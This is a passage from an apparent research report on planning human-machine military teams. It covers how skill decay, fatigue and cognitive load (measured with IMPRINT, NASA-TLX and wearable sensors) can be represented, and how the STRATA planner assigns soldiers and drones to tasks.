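The simplest way to represent a skill is as a yes-or-no qualification. TRAITS has a place for such entries, and armies already keep the records. But a "yes" for drone training can represent very different amounts of training. New American infantry and armor recruits take a 10-hour introduction to small drones (Snyder, 2026, *Fort Benning integrates virtual drone training into OSUT program of instruction*), while the Army's drone specialists train for 15 weeks (Nieberg, 2026, *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*).

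Pass-fail scores also don't show how close someone came to passing. In *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills*, a study for the US Army Research Institute, Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues (1985) trained about 140 artillery soldiers on 22 tasks and tested them again months later. After five months, only 9% passed the ammunition selection test, which allowed no mistakes, but on average the soldiers got 69% of the steps right. The pass rate is the better measure for a job that one wrong step can ruin, but it is too harsh for a job where a colleague can catch the mistake.

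A proficiency score keeps more of this information if it includes its uncertainty. Suppose a task needs a medic who will get at least 70% of the critical steps right. Medic A's score is 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and medic B's is 83 with a standard deviation of 15. If the scores follow a bell curve, A has about a 98% chance of reaching 70 and B has about an 81% chance, so the planner should pick A despite the lower score.

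Real scores can be as uncertain as B's. Landman, de Vries and Binsch (2022), in *Retention of military combat lifesaving skills during six months*, tested 40 Dutch combat lifesavers, soldiers with a few weeks' training in treating battle injuries, on a medical mannequin with fake wounds. Immediately after the course, they got an average of 83.6% of the critical actions right. Six months later the average was 72.0%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. A planner that knows only when someone took the course has to allow for all of that spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 15% of the soldiers at six months would still beat the average for the day the course ended.

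The assessors also add uncertainty. When two instructors scored the same nine soldiers, their agreement on critical actions was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Soldiers fresh from the course already made 3.4 critical errors per 20-minute scenario, and by six months they made 5.8. A planner who sees only a "yes" in the qualification column would treat all of them as equally able to save a life.

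### Learning and forgetting

A score goes out of date, so the planner also needs a curve that shows how skill changes with practice and with time. The standard learning curve is a power law:

time on attempt n = time on first attempt × n^(−b)

In the trials by Rose and colleagues, average task times fell by 18% between the first and second attempts and by 9% between the second and third. A task that took 100 seconds at first would then take 82 seconds on the second attempt and 75 on the third. Setting b to 0.29 reproduces the first drop and predicts 73 seconds for the third attempt, which is close to 75. On the same curve, the tenth attempt would still take about 52 seconds.

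For forgetting, a simple choice is exponential decay, with a half-life h in months:

skill after t months = level before training + gain from training × 0.5^(t/h)

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, gives values for h. People who did not use a skill lost half of what training had added after about 6.5 months when the test measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when it measured speed. Suppose training raised the medic from 40% to 80% of steps correct. On the accuracy curve, the medic would get 69% right after three months and 60% after six and a half. If the task requires 70%, the medic needs a refresher before the end of the third month. Reservists may get formal training only once or twice a year (Arthur, 1998). One who trains once a year would have only 28% of the gain in accuracy left by the next session.

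The exponential shape is used for convenience. If the decline followed a straight line through the same halfway point, the whole gain would be gone by 13 months, when the exponential still leaves a quarter. The Dutch lifesavers' score on critical actions fell at a nearly constant rate, by 4 points in the first two months and 7 in the next four. Their score on less critical actions fell by almost 10 points in the first two months and then by only 3 or 4 more. A different instructor scored the two-month test, which may explain part of the contrast. Landman and colleagues recommend a refresher within two months of the course, which is sensible under either shape.

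A planner that tracks only completion times can record a decline in skill as an improvement. At two months, the lifesavers completed the protocol about a minute faster than before but got more of it wrong, possibly because they were skipping steps.

Gluck, Jastrzembski and Krusmark describe a fuller model, the US Air Force Research Laboratory's Predictive Performance Equation. It combines the power law of learning with a power law of forgetting, in which skill loss is fast at first and then slows. It also includes the spacing effect, in which people remember better when they spread their practice over time. With this model, a planner can distinguish a medic who practised ten times in one week from one who practised once a month.

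### Which skills fade first

Even the skills for one weapon fade at different rates. After training, every soldier in the artillery experiment could do each of these machine-gun tasks correctly. The table gives the share who passed later:

| Machine-gun task | After two months | After five months |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing the gun | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| Taking it apart | 80.0% | 44.9% |
| Putting it together | 83.3% | 82.2% |
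| Checking that it works | 98.3% | 95.6% |

The researchers tested 60 soldiers at two months and 90 at five months. Only some soldiers took both tests, so the results don't come from the same group throughout. Most scores went up again at seven months, probably because of practice and the earlier tests.

An earlier part of the same project is more worrying for mixed teams. It trained 165 infantry soldiers on 18 tasks and found that mental skills faded much faster than physical ones. After two months, none of the soldiers tested could name vehicles correctly, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. Machines are taking over much of the physical work and leaving people to judge what is on the screen, so the section leader who judges engagement requests relies on the kind of skill these soldiers lost.

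Written instructions help a great deal. Army mechanics who worked from technical manuals made less than one error per task after two months without practice, though they were slower. The planner could usefully record whether a soldier has a good checklist, since a checklist costs much less than a course.

The project also produced a forecasting method, issued on paper and for the Apple II computer. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) explains how to use it. A trainer answers up to ten questions about a task, such as how many steps it has, whether their order matters and how good the written instructions are. Each answer earns points, and a table converts the total into the predicted share of a unit that will still be able to do the task after a given time. Forecasts and test results correlated at about 0.90. But the manual warns that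 the method "cannot predict the performance of any individual soldier", a limit SAFTE also has for fatigue.

A planner with one medic needs a forecast for that person. Collins, Sense and Krusmark (2020), in *Improving Predictive Accuracy of Models of Learning and Retention*, explored using Bayesian hierarchical modelling with the Air Force's equation. Such a model generally starts with the group's pattern and adjusts it for each person as their results come in. Much less is known about how whole teams forget. Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, call that literature very limited.

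### Supervising is a different skill from piloting

In the invented section, the drone supervisor's only listed trait is "drone training", which could mean only the ability to fly one drone by hand. Major Lucas Ziller, an infantry officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that software is making this ability less important. Ziller served as a battalion operations officer with the 82nd Airborne Division in the Middle East, where a single computer at a launch site could take in up to twenty sensor feeds at once. The specialist there checks the most important detections, spots the false ones, reconciles conflicting reports, and gets the result to the right commander. The specialist also has to keep the network running, notice when an algorithm is getting worse, and carry heavy batteries to the next site.

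*There's no "I" in HAT* (human-agent teaming), by Rebensky, Nguyen and colleagues, gives a more general list. People who work with autonomous machines need to know what the machine can and cannot do, trust it to the right degree, adapt when the job changes, and monitor its work. Monitoring includes choosing how often to check, because checking too rarely lets errors through and checking too often uses up time the machine was supposed to save. The list is plausible, but it comes largely from research on all-human teams, and the paper has no new data.

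Representing a person's skill at monitoring a machine takes at least two numbers: how often they accept its correct outputs and how often they reject its wrong ones. Suppose a drone system flags 100 vehicles as hostile and is right about 80 of them. A supervisor who accepts every flag makes the right call 80 times. A more careful supervisor accepts 72 of the 80 correct flags and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones, making the right call 84 times. The totals are close, but the careful supervisor has caught 60% of the machine's errors and the other has caught none. A test can reveal this difference only if it includes machine errors, so an exercise with reliable software provides little evidence of either supervisor's monitoring skill.

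Ziller mainly argues that the US Army should make this work a recognised speciality within its ground combat branches, because soldiers still do much of it as an extra duty. In the Modern War Institute's *Want to Maximize Drone Integration in Close Combat*, three soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division similarly propose a drone-enabled infantry soldier, "11R", modelled on the infantry's mortar specialists. They argue that as the software improves, the operator moves from flying the drone to "supervising its judgment". In a training exercise, one of their battalions found that its drone operators had become such valuable targets that they needed the skills of a reconnaissance squad to survive.

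The Army already has a drone speciality, 15X, but it belongs to the aviation branch. Nieberg reports that more than 250 soldiers had graduated by the end of August 2026 and that the Army plans for 2,000 to 3,000. The commander in charge of training defends placing the speciality in aviation on the grounds that the largest drones share airspace with jets and helicopters. The 101st's soldiers would leave those drones to aviation but give infantry specialists the small ones that company and battalion commanders use.

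The strongest objection the three soldiers consider is that the Army could simply add drone sections to its units. They reply that adding a section creates posts but doesn't recruit, certify or promote anyone. This is reasonable, though it rests heavily on one brigade's exercise. For a planner, certification may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it would provide test results where units now often rely on a sergeant's knowledge of who is good with drones. The proposal also points to an easy counting mistake. A planner that lists a soldier's rifle and drone skills without linking them will use the same soldier twice, because a rifleman who is busy with a drone is not available as a rifleman.

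### Aptitude and personality

The evidence is weak that a planner can rely on aptitude scores when nobody has tested a soldier on the task. In the artillery experiment, scores on the US military's entrance test had no systematic relationship with performance. In the infantry experiment, they correlated fairly well with performance on some tasks and not at all on others, and the researchers could find no pattern in which tasks showed a correlation. All the individual measures together explained at most about a quarter of the variation in performance after four months. The Army had already used the entrance test to select these soldiers, which narrows the differences between them and may hide part of the effect. The experiments also tested skills such as handling guns, and supervising machines may draw on other abilities.

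There is even less evidence on personality. Dubrow and Orvis (2019), in *Human-Machine Teaming*, suggest selecting people who are agreeable, conscientious, open to new experiences, comfortable with ambiguity and inclined to trust. They base this on research on human teams and test none of these traits with machines. Some of the suggestions look risky for armed teams. They say agreeable people may accept an AI system's decisions without fully understanding them, which would easily lead to automation bias in a supervisor of armed machines. Ziller wants specialists with "disciplined skepticism", and a planner that favoured trusting people might well not choose them. Until someone tests these traits on the job, the supervisor's results from a recent exercise that included some deliberately wrong detections are a much better guide.

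## How is cognitive load predicted and measured?

Before a mission, an analyst can predict cognitive load, the mental demand of a person's tasks, by scoring each task and adding up the scores of tasks that overlap. During the mission, software can estimate it from sensor readings of the person's heart, skin, eyes, brain or voice. Predictions can show when too many tasks will overlap, but how high the load will rise is much less certain. Sensor-based estimates work fairly well for people and tasks the software was trained on, but often poorly for new ones.

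### Load, fatigue, stress and difficulty

Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025), in *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, define workload as a ratio:

workload = mental resources the tasks demand / mental resources the person has available

Harder tasks demand more mental capacity, and fatigue reduces the capacity a person has. Supervising two drones is therefore a heavier load for someone who has slept four hours than for someone who is rested. Experience lowers the load, because experts do by habit what novices have to think through.

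Stress often accompanies cognitive load, but not always. Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress During Real Flight*, asked 35 pilots to rate both after each of four manoeuvres in a Cessna. The ratings correlated at about 0.63, but landing scored highest for workload and stalling the aircraft scored highest for stress. A planner that treats every raised heart rate as overload will sometimes take work away from someone who is stressed but not overloaded.

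Too little load also harms performance. *Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, describes the usual relationship for difficult tasks as an upside-down U, with performance improving as load rises to a moderate level, then declining. People with little to do for a long time lose focus, and may respond more slowly and less precisely when something happens. A planner therefore needs a lower limit on the supervisor's load as well as an overload threshold, the estimated load above which a person is expected to miss or botch tasks.

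### Adding up the channels

According to the psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several pools of mental resources, and two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pool. Most people can scan a crowd while listening to music, but they can't follow two conversations at once. The supervisor will probably find it harder to watch two video feeds than to watch one and listen to a spoken report.

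US Army researchers want to use this effect to help drone operators. In Task & Purpose's *Army looks at vibrating seats and ‘3D sound’ to keep drone operators*, they describe making each radio channel seem to come from a different direction and using vibrations to show where something needs attention. Both are meant to give the operator's overworked eyes less to take in.

The US Army's IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool) draws on the same theory. An analyst lists the tasks in a mission, their order, how long each takes and who does it. Experts then use a scale that goes up to 7 to score each task's demand on up to seven channels: sight, hearing, thinking, speech, touch, fine movement and gross movement. This method is called VACP, for visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor. IMPRINT simulates the mission and adds up the scores of all the tasks a person is doing at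 each moment.

The table applies the method to two invented moments in the drone supervisor's work, using scores that experts gave to similar pilot tasks in Andrews's thesis. None of these tasks uses the touch or movement channels.

| Task | Hearing | Thinking | Speech | Sight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the drones' status | 0 | 4.6 | 0 | 4.4 | 9.0 |
| Scan the surroundings | 0 | 6.8 | 0 | 4.4 | 11.2 |
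| Watch a drone carry out an order | 0 | 6.8 | 0 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| **Quiet moment: these three tasks** | 0 | 18.2 | 0 | 12.8 | **31.0** |
| Decide whether to override a drone | 0 | 6.8 | 0 | 4.4 | 11.2 |
| Give a drone a spoken order | 4.3 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 10.9 |
| Deal with a radio message | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| **Busy moment: all six tasks** | 7.3 | 34.2 | 4.0 | 17.2 | **62.7** |

A common overload threshold is 60. The quiet moment is well below it and the busy one is just above it. Without the radio message, the busy moment would score 53.1, so the section leader could keep the supervisor under the threshold by waiting a little before calling.

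A plain sum leaves out part of the theory behind it, because it gives two visual tasks the same total as one visual and one spoken task with equal scores. In Andrews's thesis, checking what happened to a target scores 7.6 on a display and 9.6 over a headset. A planner that minimised the total would always choose the display, even for a supervisor whose eyes were already busy. It would do better if it also used the total for each channel.

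The sum also measures only demand, so a tired supervisor gets the same score as a rested one. One crude correction is to lower the threshold in proportion to the fatigue score. At 76.7% effectiveness, the supervisor's score at 22:00 after the short night, the threshold would fall from 60 to 46. The supervisor would then be overloaded in the busy moment even without the radio message. This way of combining the two models is a guess and would need testing on tired supervisors before a planner relied on it.

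### A pilot with three drones

Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) used IMPRINT in *Reshaping Airpower* to study a fighter pilot who also directs three drones against four enemy aircraft. They took the task times and odds of success from videos of nine former military pilots in a simulated cockpit, then simulated 1,000 missions with the drones and 1,000 without.

The pilot's load averaged 42.34 with the drones and 33.83 without them. Both averages are below 60, so a planner that used only averages would have approved the mission, but in a typical run with drones the load went over 60 twice, each time as a radio message came in. The first peak reached 61, when the pilot was scanning the surroundings, assessing a target, navigating and receiving the message all at once. Without drones, the highest load in a typical run was 47.

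The drones were still useful. On average, 1.58 of the four enemy aircraft survived when the pilot had drones, compared with 3.78 when the pilot fought alone. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the gain is probably worth the extra load if somebody takes over some of the pilot's communication.

The timing of the peaks is more believable than their height, because the scores are expert judgments and the first peak exceeds the threshold by only one point. The conference paper also lists a total of 6.6 for receiving a radio message, which omits the 3.0 points for hearing listed in the thesis. If the simulation used the lower total, its radio peaks are about three points too low. The model also left out routine instrument checks and the physical strain of hard manoeuvres, both of which would probably have raised the load.

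Part of the result follows from the model's assumption that the pilot carries on with everything else while dealing with the radio. A real pilot might ignore the call for ten seconds, which would lower the peak but delay the message. The peaks therefore show when a pilot will have to drop or postpone something. Andrews and colleagues checked the model against the real pilots' mission times and results, but this doesn't confirm that the load scores match what the pilots experienced.

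In the thesis, telling a drone to attack a target scores 10.9, while a steering order such as "turn left" scores 11.6. The scores are close, but a drone takes longer to carry out the attack order, so the pilot can wait longer before giving the next one. The number of orders per hour may therefore matter more to a planner than the score of each order.

### Asking the operator

The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they think they did, how hard they had to work, and how frustrated they felt. Each scale runs from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The overall score is an average weighted toward the scales the person considers most important, though many researchers now use an unweighted average.

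Stevenson (2025), in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, used an updated version with 240 people in teams of six. Each team had three simulated vehicles, with a driver and a lookout in each. The drivers reported less load when the vehicles drove themselves. The lookouts had reported more load than the drivers to begin with, and automation did not change their load significantly. A commander who saw only the team's average load might conclude that everyone had time for another task and give it to a lookout.

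An overall score can hide differences between two people. Suppose the supervisor rates mental demand at 90 and physical demand at 10, while the machine-gunner rates them at 10 and 90. If their other four ratings match, their unweighted averages are the same. Only the supervisor has a strong reason to refuse another drone, so the planner should store the six ratings separately.

The questionnaire's biggest weakness is that people usually fill it in after the task, when they may remember only the hardest or most recent part. Asking during the mission gives fresher answers but interrupts the work, and nobody can rate their own load every few seconds. Some soldiers also say they are fine when they are close to their limit. Researchers have therefore turned to signals that people don't have to report.

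### Signals from the body

Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* tested it on military medical teams treating simulated patients in an aircraft. Heart and motion signals clearly separated rest from work, but a planner usually already knows whether a medic is working. Only one heart measure was meaningfully related to NASA-TLX workload ratings, and only after the researchers adjusted it for each person's resting level.

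Skin conductance rises as people sweat. Load can make people sweat, but so can heat, physical effort, a new situation or, in Xu and colleagues' flights, dealing with the instructor. Pupils widen with mental and visual load, but also in dim light.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers favour it partly because it picks up rapid changes (*FOCUS*, 2026). Most systems measure the strength of brain waves in a few frequency bands. Headbands and earbuds can now do this, but their reliability in real-world conditions is still limited (*ErgoAssist*, 2026). Bhagat Smith and Adams argue in *Workload Estimation for Unknown Tasks* (2024) that teams in the field can't depend on EEG and should use simpler wearable sensors such as heart monitors.

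Turning these signals into an estimate requires a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. For *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) recorded a total of 83 people doing a memory test, driving in a simulator or playing two video games, at several levels of difficulty. They cut the recordings into 40-second windows and labelled each as high or low load according to the difficulty of the level. They then trained a neural network to predict the labels and tested it on people who were not in its training data.

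The labels describe the task, not the person's mental state. A skilled player might find the hard level easy, but the classifier would still learn to classify that player's signals as "high load". Oppelt and colleagues acknowledge that their models estimate task load, the demand a task imposes.

The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random high-load window above a random low-load one, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored up to 0.87 with several kinds of sensor together. Eye tracking alone reached 0.83, facial expressions 0.74, and body signals such as heartbeat and sweating 0.62. Eye tracking is the best single choice in this comparison, at least for a supervisor who sits in front of a screen.

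More data improves the estimate but delays it. One version of the network scored 0.74 with five seconds of data and 0.82 with 90 seconds. A 90-second wait may be fine for deciding who gets the next task, but it is too long to stop a supervisor from missing an alert that lasts ten seconds.

A reasonably accurate classifier can still raise many false alarms. At a fixed cut-off, the networks were right about 75% of the time. Suppose that rate holds for both overloaded and normal windows, and the supervisor is overloaded in 10 of 100 windows. The classifier would flag 7 or 8 of the overloaded windows, but also 22 or 23 of the 90 normal ones, so about three in four alarms would be false. A planner that acted on every alarm would keep taking drones away from a supervisor who was coping.

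### Estimating five components

Most classifiers report only whether cognitive load is high or low. The roboticist Julie Adams and her colleagues estimate five components of workload: cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech. Separate estimates are more useful because the remedy depends on which component is high. For example, if the supervisor's eyes are busy but their ears are free, the system can speak a message instead of displaying it.

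The algorithm described in *SAHRTA* (2020) uses sensors that record heart rate, heart-rate variability, breathing, posture, background noise, and the speed, loudness and pitch of speech. The software calculates each signal's average, variability and trend over the last 30 seconds. Every five seconds, a separate neural network estimates each component from the relevant features.

Fortune and colleagues tested a newer version of the speech component. Thirty people steered simulated drones, watched gauges, managed fuel and answered radio calls. The number of gauges or lights needing attention each minute ranged from one in the easiest condition to twenty in the hardest. Another 18 people worked beside a robot on a simulated search for hazardous materials.

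The researchers hoped for an error below 5%, but on people who were not in the training data, the algorithm's average error was more than three times the average speech load. Its estimates for these people had a correlation of only 0.08 with the labels. The correlations were about as low when the researchers trained it on one kind of team and tested it on the other.

Bad labels may explain much of this. The labels came from IMPRINT, which assumed that people answered each radio call at a set time. In practice they answered late, missed calls or talked to themselves. The researchers then kept only the moments when IMPRINT's prediction of whether the person was speaking matched the microphone data. The error fell to 25% for new people, and to between 40% and 61% for a new kind of team. However, a planner in the field can't discard the moments when the two don't match.

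A classifier trained on labels from IMPRINT may also learn IMPRINT's mistakes. If a planner predicts the supervisor's load with IMPRINT and then checks the prediction with such a classifier, agreement between the two is little independent evidence that either is right. Better labels could come from what people did, such as when they spoke or which alerts they missed.

Bhagat Smith and Adams require an algorithm that estimates load to tell the kinds of load apart, cover all of them, and reach at least 80% accuracy, or a similarly low error, for every individual. They found that most methods fail to meet this standard, and that there was no widely accepted way to estimate load on a task missing from the training data. The lack of one is a serious problem for armies, which can't rehearse every task in advance.

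### Wrist sensors at Valiant Shield

In 2026 the US military tried cognitive load sensors during Valiant Shield, a large exercise in the Pacific. According to U.S. Pacific Command's *Measuring the Mind of the Warfighter* (2026), the researcher Sandro Scielzo monitored battle managers, who direct the defence against incoming attacks, at Andersen Air Force Base in Guam. His colleague Anthony Nguyen monitored F-35 pilots at Misawa Air Base in Japan, where pilots also trained with computer-generated drone wingmen.

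The wrist device recorded skin conductance, heart-rate variability, movement, skin temperature and air temperature. The company's classifier, built with data from pilots, estimated cognitive load from these signals. The control centre in Guam was a classified environment, so the engineers had to remove the device's wireless parts and connect it by cable.

Scielzo found that battle managers' load spiked when they talked while moving items on a screen and other people spoke to them. This fits the IMPRINT study's finding about communication peaks. But talking and moving can also change the signals from a wrist sensor, so the spikes could partly reflect physical activity.

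U.S. Pacific Command gives no accuracy figure for the battle managers or the F-35 pilots, and doesn't say how many people wore the device. It says that the company validated the classifier on pilots and published the results, but doesn't give the accuracy from that work either. An officer at Misawa said the research proves that cognitive load can be measured objectively in realistic missions. The trial showed that researchers can collect the data in a classified control centre during a live exercise, which was difficult and worth doing, but it didn't show that the load estimates were right.

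As the scenarios became harder, people reported more load, but their teams also worked together better and performed better. These results suggest that rising load is not always a warning. A planner that moved tasks away as soon as load rose might have disrupted teams that were doing well.

For now, the main use is in debriefs. Software displays the load spikes alongside the events of the mission, so a team can see whether someone was overloaded when a missile got through, and may then decide to split that person's role among several people. Debriefs are a sensible place to start because the people who were there can say whether a spike makes sense. There is less opportunity for this check when software reassigns tasks during a mission.

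### New people and new jobs

The two main objections to estimating cognitive load from bodily signals are that the signals differ between people and that movement and heat disturb them. The best recent evidence supports both.

The closest public comparison with Valiant Shield is Xu and colleagues' study of Cessna flights. Xu and colleagues used data from a wristband and a chest strap to predict whether a pilot's load was higher or lower than expected for that pilot and manoeuvre. The classifier's best score for predicting workload was 0.60 on pilots it had never seen, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. The best score rose to 0.79 when the training data included the same pilot.

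Even the 0.79 is too high, because overlapping pieces of the same manoeuvre could appear in both the training and the test data. When the researchers held back a whole manoeuvre for testing, the best workload score dropped to 0.39. They had only four manoeuvres per pilot, which is too few to train a reliable personal model. Calibrating a classifier to each soldier may well help, but there isn't enough data from these flights to measure how much.

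Test design explains much of the gap between these results and better ones. Xu and colleagues list earlier pilot studies, mostly in simulators, with accuracies of 72% to 93%. They say that in most of the wider literature, data from the same person can appear in both training and testing. A classifier can then score well by learning that person's usual heart rate or skin conductance, which doesn't help it classify people it wasn't trained on.

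Other sensors have the same problem. *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) tested wearable sensors on people left out of the training data, and average accuracy on its cognitive load dataset was only 50%. Differences between people also affect direct measurements of the brain. *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification* (2026) used light to track blood flow in the brain, and its classifier did substantially worse on new people.

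Movement disrupted the signals in the Cessna less than one might expect. The heart signal was usable in 91% of the windows, and in 87% during takeoff. The skin-conductance signal was always usable, but even a clean signal doesn't show why a person is sweating. Skin temperature was the weakest signal, probably because it changes slowly and depends on the air in the cockpit. These problems would probably be worse for a soldier who had just carried 40 kg up a hill than for a seated pilot.

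Classifiers of cognitive load have as much difficulty with new tasks as with new people. Oppelt and colleagues' classifier worked well on the driving, games and memory test when its training data included them. When they tested it on a task they had left out of training, its performance dropped sharply in some cases. A drone supervisor's classifier may therefore need new training data when the army changes the drone software, even if the supervisor stays the same.

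How well a person is doing the job seems to be a signal that transfers better. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) reports that, in video of 72 people, facial movements revealed load within a person but did not transfer reliably to others. Adding data on task performance raised accuracy on new people from 41.6% to 52.9% for one set of facial features. This is still poor, but performance data is very easy to collect, because the drone software can log how long the person takes to answer each alert and how many alerts they leave unanswered.

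For the supervisor in the invented section, a planner could use IMPRINT to find likely peaks in cognitive load before the mission, then watch the log for slower answers than the supervisor normally gives. Wrist sensors could also help once the planner has enough of the supervisor's own data. The log records a missed alert only after the supervisor has missed it. Slower answers may give some warning, but a planner also has to allow for supervisors who stop checking and keep answering quickly.

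## How does a planner turn traits into assignments?

A trait-based planner adds up what the members assigned to each task can contribute, compares the totals with what the tasks need, and searches for an assignment that meets every need. This works well in simulation for hundreds of similar machines, but nobody has shown that it works for people. A team has few people of each kind, and a night of lost sleep can weaken all of them at once.

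### Adding up the traits

The clearest example is STRATA, a planner developed with money from the US Army Research Laboratory. Ravichandar, Shaw and Chernova (2019), in *STRATA*, divide a team into species, which are groups of members with similar traits, such as medics or one type of drone. The planner keeps two tables. Q lists the traits of each species, and X lists how many members of each species are on each task. Multiplying them gives Y, the amount of each trait that each task receives:

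Y = XQ

In the invented section, each person is a species of one, because no two of them have the same traits. The drones are a species of four and the carriers a species of two. Suppose a fully rested drone supervisor can handle five drones, and the medic, who has taken a short drone course, can handle one. Q then looks like this, with the values for one member of each species:

| Species | Road watched (km) | Drones supervised | Load (kg) | Machine guns | Authority |
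|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section leader | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drone supervisor | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine-gunner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Medic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrier | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The road is 4 km long, so watching it takes four drones and enough people to supervise them. The outpost needs 200 kg of supplies, and protecting the delivery takes a machine gun. Judging engagement requests takes one person with authority.

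Under the obvious plan, the supervisor and all four drones go to the road, the gunner and both carriers go to the outpost, the leader judges the requests, and the medic stays in reserve. The drones can cover 4 × 1 = 4 km and the supervisor can oversee 1 × 5 = 5 drones, so the road has slightly more than it needs.

Load is a cumulative trait because kilograms add up across members. Speed is non-cumulative, since ten slow robots are no faster than one. STRATA turns a non-cumulative trait into a yes or no by comparing it with a minimum set by the user. In an example from Ravichandar and colleagues, four species have average speeds of 8, 2, 5 and 10 metres per second. With a minimum of 7, only the first and last count as fast enough. Adding up the yeses for each task gives the number of members on it that are fast enough.

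The comparison uses the species average, which is risky for people. The Dutch combat lifesavers, for example, averaged 72% six months after their course. If the minimum were 70%, STRATA would count all 25 soldiers in a group like this as qualified, although about 11 would probably score below 70%, given the spread in their scores. Making each soldier a separate species avoids this mistake but gives the planner a much larger problem to solve.

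### The section after a short night

Now suppose everyone in the section slept only four hours. The simplest way to account for this is to multiply the "drones supervised" column by each person's fatigue score from SAFTE, the military sleep model. The other columns should stay as they are, because a tired gunner still has a machine gun and a tired leader still has the authority to approve the use of force. The leader may lack the judgement to use that authority well, but the planner can only account for this if judgement is a separate trait.

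| Moment | Multiplier | Supervisor alone | Supervisor and medic | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 after a full night | 0.873 | 4.4 drones | 5.2 drones | 4 |
| 22:00 after four hours' sleep | 0.767 | 3.8 drones | 4.6 drones | 4 |
| 04:00, still awake | 0.556 | 2.8 drones | 3.3 drones | 4 |

At 22:00 after the short night, whether the planner sends the medic to help the supervisor depends on which goal the user has chosen. Minimum matching requires every task to get at least what it needs and doesn't penalise a surplus, so the planner sends the medic. Exact matching picks the assignment closest to the requirement and penalises a surplus as much as a shortage. The supervisor alone is 0.2 short and the pair is 0.6 over, so the planner keeps the medic in reserve and leaves the supervisor overloaded. Exact matching makes sense for spreading scarce supplies evenly, but minimum matching is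 safer for people's capacity.

Even minimum matching is too optimistic here, because a drone can't be divided between two people. After taking three drones, the supervisor has capacity for 0.8 of another, and the medic has capacity for 0.8 of one. Their combined capacity is more than enough for the fourth drone, but neither can supervise it alone without going over their limit. Since the 5 and the 0.767 are rough figures, a sensible leader would probably let the supervisor take all four drones and have the medic watch the screens too. By 04:00 the gap is too large for that, and the section has to leave part of the road unwatched or get help.

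The example also shows that STRATA needs the requirements before it plans, so it can't raise the demand for supervision when it adds a drone. Someone has to work out beforehand how much supervision four drones will need.

### Kilograms against authority

STRATA squares each shortage in a plan and adds up the squares to measure how far the plan falls short. It doesn't weight the traits, so being one kilogram short counts as much as being one approver short.

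In their experiments, Ravichandar and colleagues accepted a plan if its error was no more than 5% of the size of the requirements (the square root of the sum of their squares). For the invented section, that size is about 200, nearly all from the 200 kg of supplies, so the tolerance is about 10. The planner would therefore accept a plan with nobody to judge engagement requests, because its error is 1.

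Writing the load in tonnes reduces the requirement to 0.2 and the tolerance to about 0.3. The planner would now reject a plan without an approver, but it would accept one that left all the supplies behind, because that plan is only 0.2 short.

Dividing each trait by the amount required would remove this dependence on units, but to make authority compulsory, the planner needs a hard rule that rejects any plan without an authorized person, however well the plan does on everything else. Ravichandar and colleagues list weighting tasks and traits by importance as future work, and a military version would need this weighting from the start.

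### Moving members between tasks

STRATA doesn't choose the table X directly. It assumes that the members are already somewhere, usually in the wrong places, and chooses how fast each species should switch from one task to another. For each species, the number of members on a task changes as follows:

change per second = arrivals from other tasks − departures to other tasks

Departures from task i to task j equal k × the number of members on task i, where k is the switching rate for that route and species. The planner searches for the switching rates that meet the requirements soonest. They must also keep the numbers steady once they are right, keep the uncertainty of the totals below a limit, and stay under a maximum for each route. The maximum can reflect travel time or the time needed to change equipment.

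The experiments used a maximum rate of 0.02 per second. If 200 drones leave a task at that rate and none return, about half have left after 35 seconds. Each drone can follow the rates without waiting for individual orders, and the team can compute new rates when it loses members.

At the same rate, one person has a 50% chance of changing jobs within 35 seconds. Swapping continues even after each job has the right number of agents, because the rates stay above zero and arrivals merely balance departures. Identical drones can keep trading places with little loss beyond the travel. But a soldier who takes over a screen needs a handover, so a planner for people should assign each person to a specific job and keep them there until there is a good reason to move them.

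### One bad night or 25

People and machines vary, so STRATA gives each trait a variance as well as an average. In an example by Ravichandar and colleagues, 25 members of a species work on one task. Each covers 50 square metres on average, with a variance of 3, so together they average 1,250 square metres. The printed variance of that total is 1,875 (25² × 3).

That figure is right only if all 25 members share one random draw, so that when one is 2 square metres below average, all of them are. If they vary independently, members above average partly offset those below, and the variance of the total is 25 × 3 = 75. The standard deviation of the total is about 43 square metres with a shared draw and about 9 with independent ones. Ravichandar and colleagues describe the variance as covering differences between individuals, but their formula assumes that all members of a species vary together.

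For soldiers, the truth is in between. Differences in skill and in how well people cope with short nights partly cancel across a platoon. A night under shelling does not, because everyone lost the same sleep. A better formula separates the two:

variance of the total = n² × shared variance + n × individual variance

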